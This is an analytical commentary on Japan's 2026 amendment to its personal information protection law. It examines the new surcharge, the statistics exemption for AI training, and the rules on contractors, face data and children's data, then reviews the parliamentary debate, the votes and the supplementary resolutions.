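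Much of the criminal part takes effect on 17 January 2027, up to a year and a half before the surcharge. From the same date, a buyer that lies to an opt-out data seller about its identity or its plans can receive an administrative fine of up to 100,000 yen, which is unlikely to deter a fraud gang.

Uga approves of the new offence but does not expect many prosecutions. Police and prosecutors are busy with ordinary crime and rarely have time for offences under regulatory laws, so supporters of stronger enforcement had put their hopes in the surcharge.

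### Whether the surcharge will deter anyone

Uga criticises the surcharge for doing little more than taking back what the violator gained. The problem is easy to see with some simple arithmetic. Let G be the gain from a violation, S the surcharge, and p the probability that the Commission discovers the violation and imposes the surcharge. The violator's expected profit is

G − p × S

If the surcharge equals the gain, the violator's expected profit is (1 − p) × G, which is positive unless the violator is certain to be caught. Suppose the firm in the example has a one in five chance of being caught. Its expected surcharge is 2 million yen, so it can still expect to make 8 million yen. To reduce its expected profit to zero, the surcharge would have to be G ÷ p, or 50 million yen. The Commission's small staff lowers the chance of being caught, which raises the surcharge needed.

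The calculation leaves out other costs, such as legal fees, notifying victims, bad publicity and lost customers. For a hospital group or a large AI company, these would probably far exceed 10 million yen. A surcharge order would also show publicly that the company had profited from breaking the law and had not taken due care, which could help victims who sue. Such companies may therefore take the rules seriously even though the surcharge is small.

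Name-list brokers have less to lose from a damaged reputation, because their customers do not choose them for it and some may even prefer a broker that asks no questions. The surcharge, which the Commission designed mainly for such businesses, therefore has to provide most of the deterrence. The increase for repeat offenders helps a little, but only after the Commission has caught the same broker twice.

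Uga contrasts this with the EU and China, where the maximum fine can depend on a company's turnover. Regulators there often impose far less than the maximum, but companies still have to plan for the worst case. In Japan, a company can work out the likely maximum in advance from its sales figures and treat it as a business expense.

#### The exclusion of security failures

The other main criticism is that the surcharge does not cover careless security. *Shimbun Akahata* (2026), the newspaper of the Japanese Communist Party, reported that the party's Mikishi Daimon raised the issue at an upper house committee meeting on 24 June. He said that the expert panel's 2024 report had included security failures among the violations that could lead to a surcharge, and that the government had dropped them because business objected. He shared Uga's concern that companies could profit by neglecting security.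 The Commission's secretary-general agreed with his general description of the surcharge as a way to take away unlawful gains and deter violations.

One reasonable argument for excluding security failures is that the surcharge is based on a company's gains, which are hard to calculate in these cases. The company gains only what it saved on security, so the Commission would have to decide how much the company should have spent, and experts could easily give very different answers. But the law could have avoided this problem by using a different formula for security failures, such as a fixed amount per person affected or a share of turnover.

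The exclusion also means the surcharge does not apply to much of the Commission's work. In fiscal 2025, its guidance on poor security mainly concerned breaches caused by unauthorised access. Watanabe and Koshida list the faults it found, which included known flaws that companies had not repaired, passwords that were easy to guess and databases with the wrong access settings. A company that expected to pay a surcharge for such basic mistakes would have good reason to fix them.

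Some caution about fining companies for leaks is justified. The Commission learns about most breaches from the companies themselves, and large fines might tempt some to stay silent. Reducing fines for companies that report themselves would make this less likely, and the law already does so for the violations on the list.

#### The government's reply

The government told parliament that it had to make a "small start" because this was the first surcharge under the APPI. It promised to examine the surcharge's amount and conditions in the reviews that the law requires every three years after it takes effect.

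The argument is fair as far as the amount goes. The Commission has never calculated a surcharge, and it will have to learn how to prove gains, assess due care and defend its decisions in court. A mistake in a 10 million yen case does less damage than one in a 10 billion yen case. Starting with clear violations, such as selling data without consent, also gives honest companies less reason to avoid lawful projects.

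That reason is less convincing for leaving out security failures altogether, because the government could have started small there too. Only 863 of the 17,139 breaches that businesses reported in fiscal 2025 are known to have affected more than 1,000 people, and another 233 were of unknown size. The existing threshold would have removed at least nine out of ten cases before the Commission considered due care or harm. Enforcement could have begun with the few cases in which a company had ignored repeated warnings about a serious flaw.

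If the main part of the law takes effect in July 2028, the first promised review is due around 2031. The government plans to look at figures such as the number of public notices under the exemption and the number of times the Commission gives guidance, recommendations and orders. If the Commission has imposed hardly any surcharges by then, it could be because the threat worked, the conditions were too narrow, or the Commission missed the violations. To tell these apart, the government would need other evidence, such as audits of a random sample of businesses that have used the exemption.

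## Other changes in the bill: contractors, face data, children and further consent exceptions

The reform also changes rules that apply whether or not a company uses the statistics exemption. The rules on contractors matter most for AI, because many companies send personal data to outside firms that also develop AI models. The reform also tightens the rules on face data, children's data and contact details, and loosens some consent rules and the duty to tell people about data leaks.

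### Contractors that want to train on client data

Under the Commission's existing guidance, if a contractor uses a client's data for its own purposes, the client has in effect given the data to a third party. Watanabe explains that the old law tried to prevent this mainly by requiring the client to supervise the contractor. In its January 2026 policy, the Commission reported that supervision sometimes failed and that some contractors had used data independently, beyond the work they were hired to do.

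The new Article 30-3 directly prohibits a contractor from handling the data beyond what the job requires, except where a law provides for this or in an emergency such as a disaster. According to Watanabe, the prohibited uses include training a general AI model, improving the contractor's own product and searching the data for sales leads. A contractor cannot justify these uses just by saying they improve its service.

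If an insurer hires a firm to transcribe and summarise customer calls, the firm may use an AI model for that work, but it may not use the calls to train a model that it sells to banks. It would need another legal basis for that training, such as the customers' consent or the sharing route of the statistics exemption.

The penalties are uneven. The firm owes no surcharge for breaking Article 30-3 if it trains its own model on the calls as a contractor, but it can owe one if it receives the same calls through the sharing route and trains a model it did not announce. The Commission can order the firm to stop in both cases.

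#### Purely mechanical work

Under Article 58-2, contractors that make no decisions about how to handle the data are exempt from most of the APPI's duties. The secretariat's October outline gives the example of a firm that types in records exactly as its client instructs. The contract must specify how the contractor will handle the data and let the client monitor the work, for instance by requiring prompt reports of leaks, and the contractor must follow it. The contractor must still keep the data secure and stay within the scope of the work it was hired to do.

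Watanabe doubts that an AI service qualifies if its provider uses customers' prompts or chat logs to improve its models, because the provider is then making its own decisions about the data. A provider that only returns an answer and deletes the prompt is more likely to qualify. But few clients could specify every step a large model takes to process a prompt, so the Commission will need to explain how detailed the instructions must be.

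Under existing guidance, a cloud company that stores data falls outside the contractor rules if its contract and access controls keep it from handling them. The reform keeps this exception. However, a storage company that adds an AI assistant to search and summarise its customers' files will probably struggle to argue that it does not handle the data. The Commission had already warned in March 2024 that the rules apply to cloud companies that handle data.

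The reform has no transitional rule that treats existing contracts as adequate. Watanabe therefore advises companies to start with their longest-running contracts, especially those with cloud firms.

### Hiring a contractor or using the exemption

A company that wants an outside firm to analyse personal data can often choose between the two routes, which divide the duties differently:

| | Firm as contractor | Firm as recipient under the exemption |
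|---|---|---|
| Deciding how to handle the data | The client decides | The firm decides, within the announced work |
| Supervision | The client must choose the firm carefully, sign a suitable contract and monitor the work | The provider has no duty to supervise, but needs to check the firm if it wants to be safe from a surcharge |
| Public notice | Neither has to publish one | Both must publish one |
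| Written agreement | The contract defines the job | Both must agree that the exemption applies |
| Limits on use | The contract and Article 30-3 bind the firm | Article 30-2 binds the firm |
| Passing the data on | Depends mainly on the contract | The law forbids it, with narrow exceptions |

The contractor route is harder to use when several companies want to pool their data. If five retailers hire the same firm, each has to supervise it, even if their trade association chose the firm. In the May newsletter, Watanabe advises the firm to keep each retailer's records in a separate system, calculate the results separately and combine only the totals.

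This works well for a table of average spending by age. It is less suitable for AI, because developers usually train models on individual records. The sharing route suits pooled training better, though the retailers and the firm then have to coordinate their public notices.

A hospital that hires a contractor to analyse patient records takes on no extra duties on account of the records being sensitive. Watanabe expects that the exemption may require more detailed public notices for sensitive information. Patients may therefore learn less about a contractor's work than about work done under the exemption, even though the contractor has less freedom to use their records.

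### Face data

A shop camera can record a customer's face from several metres away without the customer noticing. Software can then measure features such as the eyes, nose and mouth and convert them into a code that can be used to identify the person on later visits. Uga points out that these codes are unique to a person and stay linked to them almost permanently, yet the old law had no special rules for such codes.

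The reform creates a category for such codes in Article 16(5). The code must come from a bodily feature that a business can capture without special technology or great expense, and without the person easily noticing. The government will specify the features by cabinet order and mainly has faces in mind. The law firm Baker McKenzie also mentions fingerprints in its summary of the bill, but codes from ordinary fingerprint readers probably fall outside the definition because people usually notice when they press a finger on a scanner.

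An ordinary photograph is not face data in this sense, and neither is footage that a business uses only to count a crowd. A developer that trains an image generator on photographs therefore has to follow the special rules only if it also creates codes for recognising people. The general rules on personal information still apply to the photographs.

A business that handles face data has three new obligations.

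**Notice.** Before handling face data, an organisation must tell people, or make it easy for them to find out, its identity, its purpose in using the data, which bodily features it records and how they can make requests. Watanabe says a sign reading only "face recognition in use" will not be enough. Exceptions include handling based on a law and helping public bodies with their legal duties.

People can demand that a business stop using their face data or providing it to others, even if the business has broken no rules. This right also has some exceptions. The Commission listed the right first in its official reason for the bill, before the surcharge and the statistics exemption (quoted in Oh-Ebashi, 2026).

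The opt-out procedure, which lets a business share other data with third parties unless the person objects, does not cover face data. To share face data, the business needs consent or another statutory exception.

The right to stop use is hard to exercise when a shop knows a customer only as a code, because the shop cannot find the right record unless the customer lets it scan their face again. The government told parliament that a business may do this temporarily to delete the data but may not use the new scan for anything else. Critics in the upper house replied that few people would agree to another scan. They have a point, since the people making these requests may object to face recognition itself.

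Despite the ban on opt-out sales, a company could apparently still give face data to an AI developer without consent under the statistics exemption, which is one of the remaining legal grounds. The finished model would have to contain only general patterns, not codes for recognising particular people.

### Children under 16

The APPI previously had no special rules for children. The Commission's guidelines said a guardian generally had to consent for children up to about 12 to 15. The reform sets the limit at 16. In parliament, the government justified this age by citing those guidelines, the age at which a witness can take an oath in Japanese civil proceedings, and the EU's general privacy law, which lets member states choose a limit between 13 and 16.

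Under Article 40-2, a business that needs consent to handle the data of a child under 16 must get it from the child's legal guardian, usually a parent. Notices also go to the guardian. There are exceptions, for example when the business has a good reason for not knowing that the person is a child.

This article changes who must consent but does not add a new consent requirement. A developer that meets the conditions of the statistics exemption apparently does not need a guardian's consent to train on a child's data, just as it does not need an adult's consent to train on that adult's data.

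The guardian can, however, ask a business to stop using or sharing the child's data without showing that the business did anything wrong. According to Baker McKenzie, the business can refuse if the guardian consented when it collected the data, or if it clearly needs the data to perform a contract. The first exception could weaken the right considerably. If a parent agreed to a learning app's terms when their child was eight, the company may be able to refuse to stop using the data when the child is fourteen. An expert witness in parliament argued that businesses should not be able to refuse so easily, and that people should be able to erase their childhood data once they grow up.

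Under Article 58-3, businesses are to give priority to the child's best interests. Baker McKenzie describes this as a duty to make best efforts, so it is weaker than the consent rule, but it could still affect how the Commission interprets other duties. Watanabe suggests it could guide the assessment of addictive designs, pressure to spend money and biased recommendation algorithms, even where a parent has consented.

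The law does not say how to check a user's age. Watanabe thinks asking for a date of birth or providing a tick box may be enough for a low-risk service, but not if the business knows or could easily tell that the user is a child. Asking every user for an identity document would be more reliable, but the business would collect sensitive documents from millions of adults to protect a smaller number of children.

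The government told parliament that an abusive parent can still consent for a child unless a court has removed or suspended their parental authority. Uga wants the Commission to address conflicts of interest between children and guardians in its detailed rules, and notes that some local governments once required the child's consent as well as the guardian's in such cases. That requirement would help an older child more than a very young one, who may not understand the request.

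Members of parliament also worried that schools or companies could combine data on parents' incomes, children's health and test results to treat children differently. The government replied that it would be unlawful for a developer to build or publish an AI model if it foresaw that the model was likely to encourage illegal discrimination. This is based on the existing ban on improper use, which also applies to adults' data. The ban will be hard to enforce against a developer that did not expect its model to have this effect.

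### Contact details and online identifiers

A list of phone numbers without names may not count as personal information, but a fraudster can still call every number on it. Under the old law, data sellers often assumed they could trade such lists fairly freely.

The reform creates a category for information that lets someone reach a particular person without identifying them. It covers addresses, telephone numbers, email addresses and online identifiers such as cookie IDs, as well as data that a business can easily match to these details. Data in which a company has replaced email addresses with codes therefore stays in the category if the company keeps the table linking each code to an address.

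Article 31-2 prohibits businesses from obtaining such information by deceit or other improper means, and from using it in a way that could encourage illegal or unjust acts. A scraper that registers fake accounts to collect email addresses may break the first rule. Watanabe warns that AI sales tools could break the second, for instance if a company uses one to find people who have trouble saying no and write messages aimed at them.

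Most of the APPI's other duties still do not apply to this information. A business does not need to state a purpose for using it, keep it secure or report a leak. Uga thinks the law should at least have required security measures, since phishing gangs can do serious harm with a stolen list of email addresses. This criticism is convincing because the new rules punish misuse by the business that holds the list but do little to stop criminals from stealing it.

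### Further exceptions to consent

Three other changes loosen the consent rules on using data for a new purpose, acquiring sensitive information and providing data to third parties. Unlike the statistics exemption, these exceptions can cover uses that directly concern an individual.

#### Uses that plainly match a person's wishes

A business will not need consent if the circumstances in which it obtained the data make clear that the use is not against the person's wishes and so does not harm their rights or interests. The standard example is a hotel booking site that passes a guest's details to the hotel, which the guest expects and which is necessary for the stay.

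The exception also covers sensitive information. The government gave parliament the example of a travel package that includes medical recuperation, where the organiser has to pass on health details to provide the service. It stressed that businesses cannot decide for themselves what counts as necessary, and that Commission rules will define the scope.

Whether the exception applies depends on what the person would reasonably expect. Watanabe says that a sentence hidden in general terms of service does not make a use expected, and that a bank could not rely on this exception to train AI on the details of its customers' money transfers. The exception is therefore unlikely to become a second route to AI training without consent.

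#### Public health and safety

The old exceptions for protecting life, body or property and for public health applied only if consent was hard to get. A business that had everyone's telephone number could rarely be sure that it met this condition. Under the reform, a business can also use these exceptions if it has reasonable grounds for not asking for consent.

Watanabe expects this to make it easier for companies to share information about organised telephone scams. A bank may be able to contact a suspected fraudster, but asking for their consent would warn them. The new wording could also help with public health data, but cautious hospitals may wait for the Commission's guidance because "reasonable grounds" is vague.

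#### Hospitals as research bodies

In its January 2026 policy, the Commission proposed stating explicitly that the existing research exception for academic institutions also covers organizations that provide medical care. Even a hospital that does not belong to a university could then rely on the exception to compare how well its patients recovered after two kinds of surgery.

This may be useful for medical AI because the research exception does not require the result to be free of information about individuals, so it could cover work that does not count as statistics creation. But Watanabe cautions that a company cannot use the exception for product development or sales merely by calling the work research. As with universities, a company that takes part will generally need to do the research jointly.

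### Telling people about data leaks

Under the old law, a business that had to report a leak to the Commission also had to notify everyone affected, unless this was difficult, for example because it had no contact details. The reform lets it use an alternative, such as a public announcement, if the lack of individual notice is unlikely to harm people's rights.

The secretariat's October outline gives the example of a leak containing only a company's internal customer IDs, which mean almost nothing to an outsider without the company's records. Watanabe suggests that a file sent by mistake to a trusted business partner could also be low-risk if the partner confirms deleting it. A leak of names and contact details to an unknown recipient would not be low-risk, because the people affected may need to watch for fraud or change their passwords.

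Baker McKenzie points out that the change does not remove the duty to report leaks to the Commission. It should spare people some pointless warnings, which may make them pay more attention to serious ones. However, the company responsible for a leak will be the first to judge how harmful it is, and it has an incentive to play down the danger. An internal ID can also identify someone later if a second leak exposes the table that links it to a name. Watanabe advises companies that decide against individual notice to record who made the decision, when and why. The Commission could then check that record when it receives the company's report.

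## The debate in parliament, May to July 2026

The cabinet submitted the bill on 7 April 2026, and parliament took about three months to pass it. Much of the debate concerned whether a hospital or a city could hand over unpublished medical histories, with names attached, without the patients' consent. The government said it could, provided the recipient used the records only to create statistics.

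A special committee in each house examined the bill before the full house voted. Two July newsletters by Watanabe give the main dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | The lower house committee questions the government about named medical records |
| 14 May | The lower house committee hears expert witnesses |
| 21 May | The lower house committee approves the bill and adopts a supplementary resolution |
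| 26 May | The lower house passes the bill |
| 17 June | The upper house committee begins its questioning |
| 19 June | The upper house committee hears expert witnesses |
| 8 July | The upper house committee rejects an amendment, approves the bill and adopts its own resolution |
| 10 July | The upper house passes the bill, which completes its enactment |

On 7 April, the cabinet approved the bill and sent it to parliament. Some websites wrongly reported that Japan had enacted the law in April.

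In *Japan AI data debate puts privacy in political spotlight* (26 June), Sakamaki (2026) described the debate as unusually heated but expected it to influence later reforms more than this bill. The monthly magazine *FACTA* complained in its July issue that the public had seen almost nothing of such an important change. Both descriptions can be right. Jiji Press' short report on the 26 May vote, *Japan Lower House OKs Bill to Revise Personal Info Protection Law*, covered the new fines but did not mention the consent exemption.

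### The government's answer on named records

The questioner on 12 May belonged to the Centrist Reform Alliance, which lower house members of the Constitutional Democratic Party and Komeito had formed before the February election. The member feared that the state, local governments, companies and even sole traders could receive medical histories as raw data, including names and addresses. According to Watanabe, the government confirmed that the exemption covers unpublished sensitive information and that public bodies can receive it too. A city can also supply residents' health records to a company under the parallel rules for the public sector.

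The government cited the exemption's conditions as limits, including the ban on sending names that are clearly unnecessary and easy to delete. It added that the recipient will have to delete unneeded items as it goes along, and that the Commission will specify the required measures in its rules.

An opposition member repeatedly asked for a rule requiring hospitals to delete names and addresses from medical histories before sharing them. Digital Minister Hisashi Matsumoto refused, saying that removing names from unstructured records would burden hospitals too heavily.

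Matsumoto, a former emergency doctor, gave the example of images that track pancreatic cancer over time. He said that nobody needs the patient's name for this and that the government would ask hospitals to delete clearly unnecessary information beforehand. A developer needs to know which scans belong to the same patient, but a code can show that as well as a name can.

The two sides therefore agreed that hospitals should remove unneeded names, but disagreed about cases where this was difficult. Their rules would give the same result for a table of blood tests. But if a hospital wanted to send 50,000 free-text letters between doctors, the opposition's rule would require it to find and remove the names first, while under the government's rule it could argue that removal was too difficult and send the letters unchanged.

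Matsumoto's argument about cost is reasonable, but it is a better argument for exempting some records than for having no general duty to remove names. A law could require hospitals to remove names and let them apply for exceptions, or require reasonable efforts for free text. Software that finds names in text is also improving, so the burden should shrink. Leaving names in could seriously harm patients, because hackers who stole the records from the developer would need no special skill to work out whose they were.

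The government is also planning a national database of electronic medical records, which will hold them in anonymised or pseudonymised form, according to a report by its regulatory reform council dated 29 June 2026. The comparison with a small hospital is not entirely fair, because a national database has dedicated staff and can impose a standard format. But the plan shows that the government regards removing names as normal when it has the resources.

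Some government supporters also wanted more protection. A member of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed guidelines for medicine and other fields, better data preparation by providers, and encouragement for privacy-enhancing technologies. The Centrist Reform Alliance wanted pseudonymisation to be the rule for medical histories.

Watanabe concludes from the government's answers that the Commission's rules and guidelines will push businesses to delete or pseudonymise sensitive information before sharing it or training on it, and advises companies not to plan on using raw data. The advice is prudent, but the conclusion may be too optimistic, because the secretariat's October outline still lets providers share some data that the recipient does not need.

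### Doctors and hospitals

According to *FACTA*, the Japan Medical Association, the country's main professional body for doctors, called the plan "extremely dangerous". A respondent to the 2025 consultation had used the same words and feared that the plan could destroy patients' trust in their doctors.

The government mostly answered by citing the exemption's conditions. These reduce the chance that a patient suffers harm, but the doctors' argument does not depend on data being misused. A patient who believes that a company may read their file might not tell a psychiatrist about their drug use, even if no company ever asks for the file. It is unclear whether many patients would react this way, and this probably depends on how hospitals use the exemption in its first few years.

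#### The duty of confidentiality

Under Japan's Penal Code, a doctor who reveals a patient's secret without good reason commits a crime. A Centrist Reform Alliance member asked whether the exemption would count as a good reason. A parliamentary vice-minister from the health ministry replied that it would not automatically count as one.

This answer protects patients, but it makes the exemption less useful. Parliament was removing the need for consent because hospitals cannot realistically ask every patient. If a doctor might still be committing a crime by sharing data, a hospital's lawyer will probably recommend asking for consent or deleting the names, the two things the government did not want to require. The government could have stated in the bill when sharing under the exemption is lawful for doctors, but it left this to later guidance.

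#### A stricter law for medical data

Another objection concerned the Next-Generation Medical Infrastructure Act, a 2017 law on using medical records for research. It allows only government-certified organisations to collect identifiable records from hospitals. These organisations remove or replace the identifying details, then supply the data to researchers and companies. The Centrist Reform Alliance called it a "reversal" that the law written specially for medical data requires certification, while the general privacy law would now let an uncertified company receive the same records to develop AI.

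The government replied that the two laws have different purposes. The APPI covers every industry, and its exemption applies only to creating statistics. It argued that requiring certification would restrict who could enter the market and so defeat the aim of encouraging data use.

This reply is partly right. The 2017 law produces datasets that still contain one record per patient, which many researchers can study, whereas the exemption is meant to produce only general patterns. But the reply concerns the finished product, and the critics were worried about the raw records. Under the 2017 law, a certified organisation sees the patients' names and the companies that use the data do not, whereas the exemption means a company may see the names itself even though the government has not checked whether it can protect them.

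#### A hospital that would not use the exemption

*Akahata* reported the evidence of four witnesses who appeared before the upper house committee on 19 June. One of them, Professor Kuroda of Kyoto University Hospital, said that the exemption had no advantages and could make hospitals, the public and foreign research institutes distrust the system. He said that providing patient data this way would be too frightening for a hospital.

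*Akahata* also reports Kuroda as saying that there would be no duty to protect the data against leaks. As stated, this is wrong, because the new articles require recipients to keep the data secure. His concern is understandable, however, since recipients do not have to pass a security check before they receive the data and owe no surcharge if they neglect this duty.

The professor's evidence matters because the exemption allows hospitals to share records but does not require them to. If large university hospitals refuse, developers will get little of the data that the government had in mind. He cannot speak for every hospital, though. A smaller hospital might agree to share its records if it were offered payment, but it would probably have fewer staff who can check a contract or clean a dataset.

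### Consent and the missing right to refuse

The Communist Party objected to the exemption in principle. Before the upper house committee voted on 8 July, the party's Mikishi Daimon argued that the bill would in effect dismantle the rule that personal information may be passed on only with the person's consent. According to *Akahata*, he argued that the constitutional right to privacy gives people a right to control their own information, so the government may not simply declare consent unnecessary. The newspaper had made a similar argument in an editorial on 25 June about companies receiving medical histories with names and addresses.

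This statement of constitutional law goes further than Japan's Supreme Court has. In 2008, the court upheld a national network of residents' registration data that operated without their consent. It recognised a freedom not to have personal information disclosed to third parties without good reason, but did not say that every disclosure needs consent. Under that ruling, the question would be whether AI development, with the conditions in the new law, is a good enough reason. The 2008 case is only a rough guide, because officials ran the network and it held mainly names, addresses, birth dates and sex. It would be harder to justify letting a company have unpublished medical histories.

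Daimon's moral argument matches the view of some experts who had told the Commission that people should have a say in how their data is used, even when the use does not harm them. The government started instead from the Commission's test of whether a use directly affects the person. Safeguards against leaks or misuse cannot settle this disagreement.

A right to opt out would have been a compromise between the two, but the bill gives adult patients no such general right. In a briefing on the Constitutional Democratic Party's website, Ryo Koriyama's office (2026) wrote that earlier reforms had mostly added protection, while this one could shift the law towards letting data move without the involvement of the person concerned.

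The government's closest reply is the requirement that each business publish a notice, which lets journalists, consumer groups and the Commission see which businesses are sharing what data. The notice helps patients less, because they may learn that a hospital is about to share their records but have no way to stop it. Changing hospitals would not help, since the old hospital would still have the records.

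An opt-out seems workable for hospitals, because the 2017 law requires them to notify patients before giving records to a certified organisation and lets patients refuse. One argument against extending this is that people who refuse may differ from those who do not. If many patients with HIV opted out, a model might work less well for them. Parliament accepted this drawback in 2017. A stronger argument is that developers who crawl the web usually cannot contact the people mentioned on a page. Parliament could have given an opt-out to hospital patients and not to everyone on the internet, but according to Watanabe's summary, the committees argued far more about names than about a right to refuse.

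Gono, who heads the secretariat of a national federation of consumer organisations, told the upper house committee on 19 June that the bill would greatly damage the protection of individual rights. According to *Akahata*, her complaints included the weaker consent principle and the absence of collective lawsuits. She also said people had told consumer groups that some businesses with self-service checkouts would not say whether the machines collected face data. The reform's new notice rules address that case directly, but it illustrates the risk of relying on businesses to disclose what they are doing.

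### Profiling, leaks from models and foreign companies

Opposition members feared that companies would use AI to infer people's traits and treat them differently. *FACTA* warned of a dystopia in which companies use data to judge people and discriminate against them. Daimon said the bill contained no measures to regulate this.

The government pointed out that the exemption does not cover scoring individuals, and relied on the existing ban on improper use for the rest. The exclusion of scoring does protect the patients whose records a company receives.

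Most profiling does not need the exemption. A shop that guesses a customer's religion from their purchases is using data it already holds, under rules that the reform hardly changes. The exemption could make such guesses more accurate if a company trains a model on pooled records and later applies it to its own customers. So the opposition was right about the gap in the law, although excluding medical histories from the exemption would not have filled it. Both houses acknowledged the gap in supplementary resolutions, which mention the guessing of people's beliefs from browsing and shopping histories, and asked the government to keep studying rules on profiling.

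Expert witnesses warned that a trained model may still contain personal information. The government promised that the Commission rules would require measures against restoring it, and said that anyone who improperly reconstructs personal information from statistics is already breaking the ban on improper acquisition. The ban lets the Commission act against an attacker it can identify, but it does little when a chatbot accidentally gives someone's diagnosis to a user who has done nothing improper.

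The right-wing populist party Sanseito opposed the bill for a different reason, which was concern about Japan's control over its own data. Critics of the bill warned that Japan could become a "digital colony" of foreign technology companies. Members of Sanseito and the Democratic Party for the People also asked about businesses with links to foreign intelligence services, and whether Japan needed a law requiring foreign agents to register.

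The government pointed to the existing rules on transfers abroad and said it did not plan to restrict companies from countries that refuse to share their own data with Japan. It said Japan can serve a surcharge order on a foreign company through Japanese consulates and seize the company's assets in Japan, but acknowledged that collecting the money is hard if the company has none there. This is unlikely to matter for large American AI companies, which do a lot of business in Japan. Sanseito's worry is better founded for a small foreign company that obtains a dataset and has no office or customers in Japan.

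### The case for the bill

The government mainly argued that Japan needs more data to compete in AI. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026), a Jiji Press report on the final vote, says the exemption is meant to strengthen Japan's position in the global AI race. In committee, Matsumoto also claimed that the finished statistics or models would not concern any individual, and that strict requirements at the start would prevent useful projects.

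The medical argument is more persuasive. The regulatory reform council called it extremely important to make medical and care records easier to use, listing better treatment, new drugs and devices, lower medical spending and preparation for the next epidemic among the benefits. A model that detects pancreatic cancer earlier could save lives, while a consent requirement would protect patients from a risk that may be small. However, the council was discussing medical data policy in general. It did not show that developers need patients' names, or that they could not get enough data under the 2017 law.

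The competitiveness argument would also be stronger with an estimate of how many projects the old consent rules had stopped, and Watanabe's summary of the debate contains none. The number is plausibly large, but parliament had to accept this without evidence.

Business federations, not individual AI developers, seem to have presented most of the industry's case. None of the four witnesses on 19 June represented a developer. Four members of Otsu's city assembly called for the bill to be scrapped in a draft opinion of 3 July. They traced the bill to demands that Keidanren, JANE and six other business groups sent to the Commission in April 2024. These groups wanted looser consent rules, fewer duties such as reporting leaks, and no surcharge or collective lawsuits.

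They got much of this, although the surcharge went ahead. Akira Nagatsuma of the Centrist Reform Alliance put the point more sharply on 27 May, the day after the lower house vote. *FACTA* quotes him telling Matsumoto in another committee that the minister was doing whatever businesses wanted, and that this raised doubts about his role as the minister responsible for the Commission. The accusation is hard to assess because the exemption also had support outside business. The Commission had consulted scholars too, and most of them thought that AI training did not require involving the individual.

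Two witnesses on 19 June showed that people could support data use without opposing stronger protection. Daimon asked whether better safeguards would make people more willing to let businesses use their data. Professor Inatani of Kyoto University, who favoured the bill, agreed that data can circulate only if there is trust. Ishikawa, a lawyer at Nishimura & Asahi, said that surcharges do not deter companies from using data, which contradicted what business groups had argued for two years. *Akahata*, which reported these answers, had an obvious interest in publishing ones that helped its party's case.

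Uga was more positive than the opposition about the bill as a whole. In his 28 May interview, he said it sought a balance between tighter and looser rules. He said its greatest merit was that it took a first step towards proper enforcement, since people abroad had criticised Japanese laws as toothless.

On 29 June, Tottori's prefectural assembly rejected a petition asking it to oppose the bill. The chair of the responsible committee repeated the government's main points: businesses may use the data only to make statistics, recipients have strict security duties, the law forbids other uses, and the Commission will supervise them strictly. The first three points describe the law accurately, but the fourth is a prediction, and the Commission is thinly staffed.

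### The votes and the defeated amendment

The governing Liberal Democratic Party and Japan Innovation Party voted for the bill in both houses, as did two opposition parties, the Democratic Party for the People and Team Mirai. The two opposition parties supported wider use of data but wanted clear rules and effective enforcement.

In the lower house, the Centrist Reform Alliance and Sanseito voted against the bill. The Centrist Reform Alliance supported a companion bill that lets certified companies use government data, such as maps, to develop self-driving vehicles. It therefore objected to the treatment of sensitive information, especially medical records, rather than to data use in general.

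The Constitutional Democratic Party and Komeito, which still sit separately in the upper house, both opposed the bill there. *Akahata* lists the other opponents on 10 July as the Communist Party, Sanseito, Reiwa Shinsengumi, the Social Democratic Party and Okinawa Whirlwind, a small regional group.

Two days earlier, the Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito and Okinawa Whirlwind had proposed an amendment in committee to remove sensitive information from the statistics exemption. Watanabe reports that only a minority supported it but gives no breakdown by party. The four parties that then approved the bill had enough votes to defeat the amendment even if Sanseito and the Communists backed it.

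The amendment would have settled the dispute over medical histories, because hospitals would still have needed patients' consent or another legal basis to share them. It would also have eliminated the collection route, which exists only to let businesses acquire public sensitive information without consent. A company crawling the web would then have been in the same legal position as in 2023.

Ordinary data could still have been shared without consent. Retailers, for example, could have pooled sales records that revealed nothing sensitive. Medical AI development would have lost the most.

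A narrower amendment that left the rules on web crawling alone and required hospitals to pseudonymise unpublished medical histories before sharing them might have been easier to defend. The Centrist Reform Alliance had asked for something close to this in the lower house, and Matsumoto had said that names were unnecessary in his example. The government would probably have raised the problem of free text again, but it would have had to explain why an exception for difficult cases was not enough.

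### Two supplementary resolutions

After approving the bill, each committee adopted a supplementary resolution with 14 requests to the government. Such resolutions are not binding, which makes it easier for a bill's opponents to support them. The Centrist Reform Alliance co-sponsored the lower house resolution with the four parties that supported the bill. In the upper house committee, only those four parties voted for the bill, but seven groups sponsored the resolution, so some of the bill's opponents must have co-sponsored it.

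The two texts cover the same subjects in the same order. Both ask the Commission to consult widely on its rules, and both call for more staff and money for the Commission and continued work on collective lawsuits. On AI, the upper house made several changes to the lower house's text, which Watanabe reprints in full:

| Subject | Lower house, 21 May | Upper house, 8 July |
|---|---|---|
| AI development | Do not discourage it too much | Do not discourage it too much, and protect people's rights properly |
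| Meaning of statistics creation | Do not interpret it so narrowly that the exemption shrinks in practice | Interpret it properly |
| Re-identification | Ensure that nobody can identify a person by matching the data with other information | The same, while fully considering the risk that AI models identify people or infer sensitive information |
| Public notices | Make them easy for people to find; the Commission should follow the situation and publish information | The Commission should also monitor notices, including those of foreign companies, and demand reports where appropriate |
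| Sensitive information | Ensure good security and supervision of contractors | Give it priority in the Commission's supervision; clarify doctors' duty of confidentiality in revised medical guidelines |
| Surcharge | Publish clear guidelines so that businesses do not become too cautious | Publish clear guidelines, and keep reviewing the amount and conditions |

Watanabe emphasises what the upper house added, above all the risk from AI models, which the expert witnesses had raised. Its omissions may be as important. The lower house had told the government not to interpret statistics creation narrowly. The upper house instead asked for proper interpretation, which a regulator could cite for either a broad or a narrow reading. It also dropped the lower house's concern that the surcharge might make businesses too cautious.

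The requests conflict because the more certain the Commission wants to be that a finished model cannot identify anyone, the fewer models will qualify for the exemption. A small model that predicts pneumonia from X-rays might pass a strict test, while a large language model that can repeat parts of its training text might not. If the Commission follows the lower house and keeps the exemption broad, it will have to accept some risk that personal information remains in models.

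The upper house's wording on inference is even more demanding if taken literally. Language models can infer illness from general patterns alone, so preventing this entirely would exclude most of the systems for which the government created the exemption. But the upper house asked the government only to "fully consider" the risk, so the Commission could comply by requiring developers to test for such inferences and block the most harmful ones.

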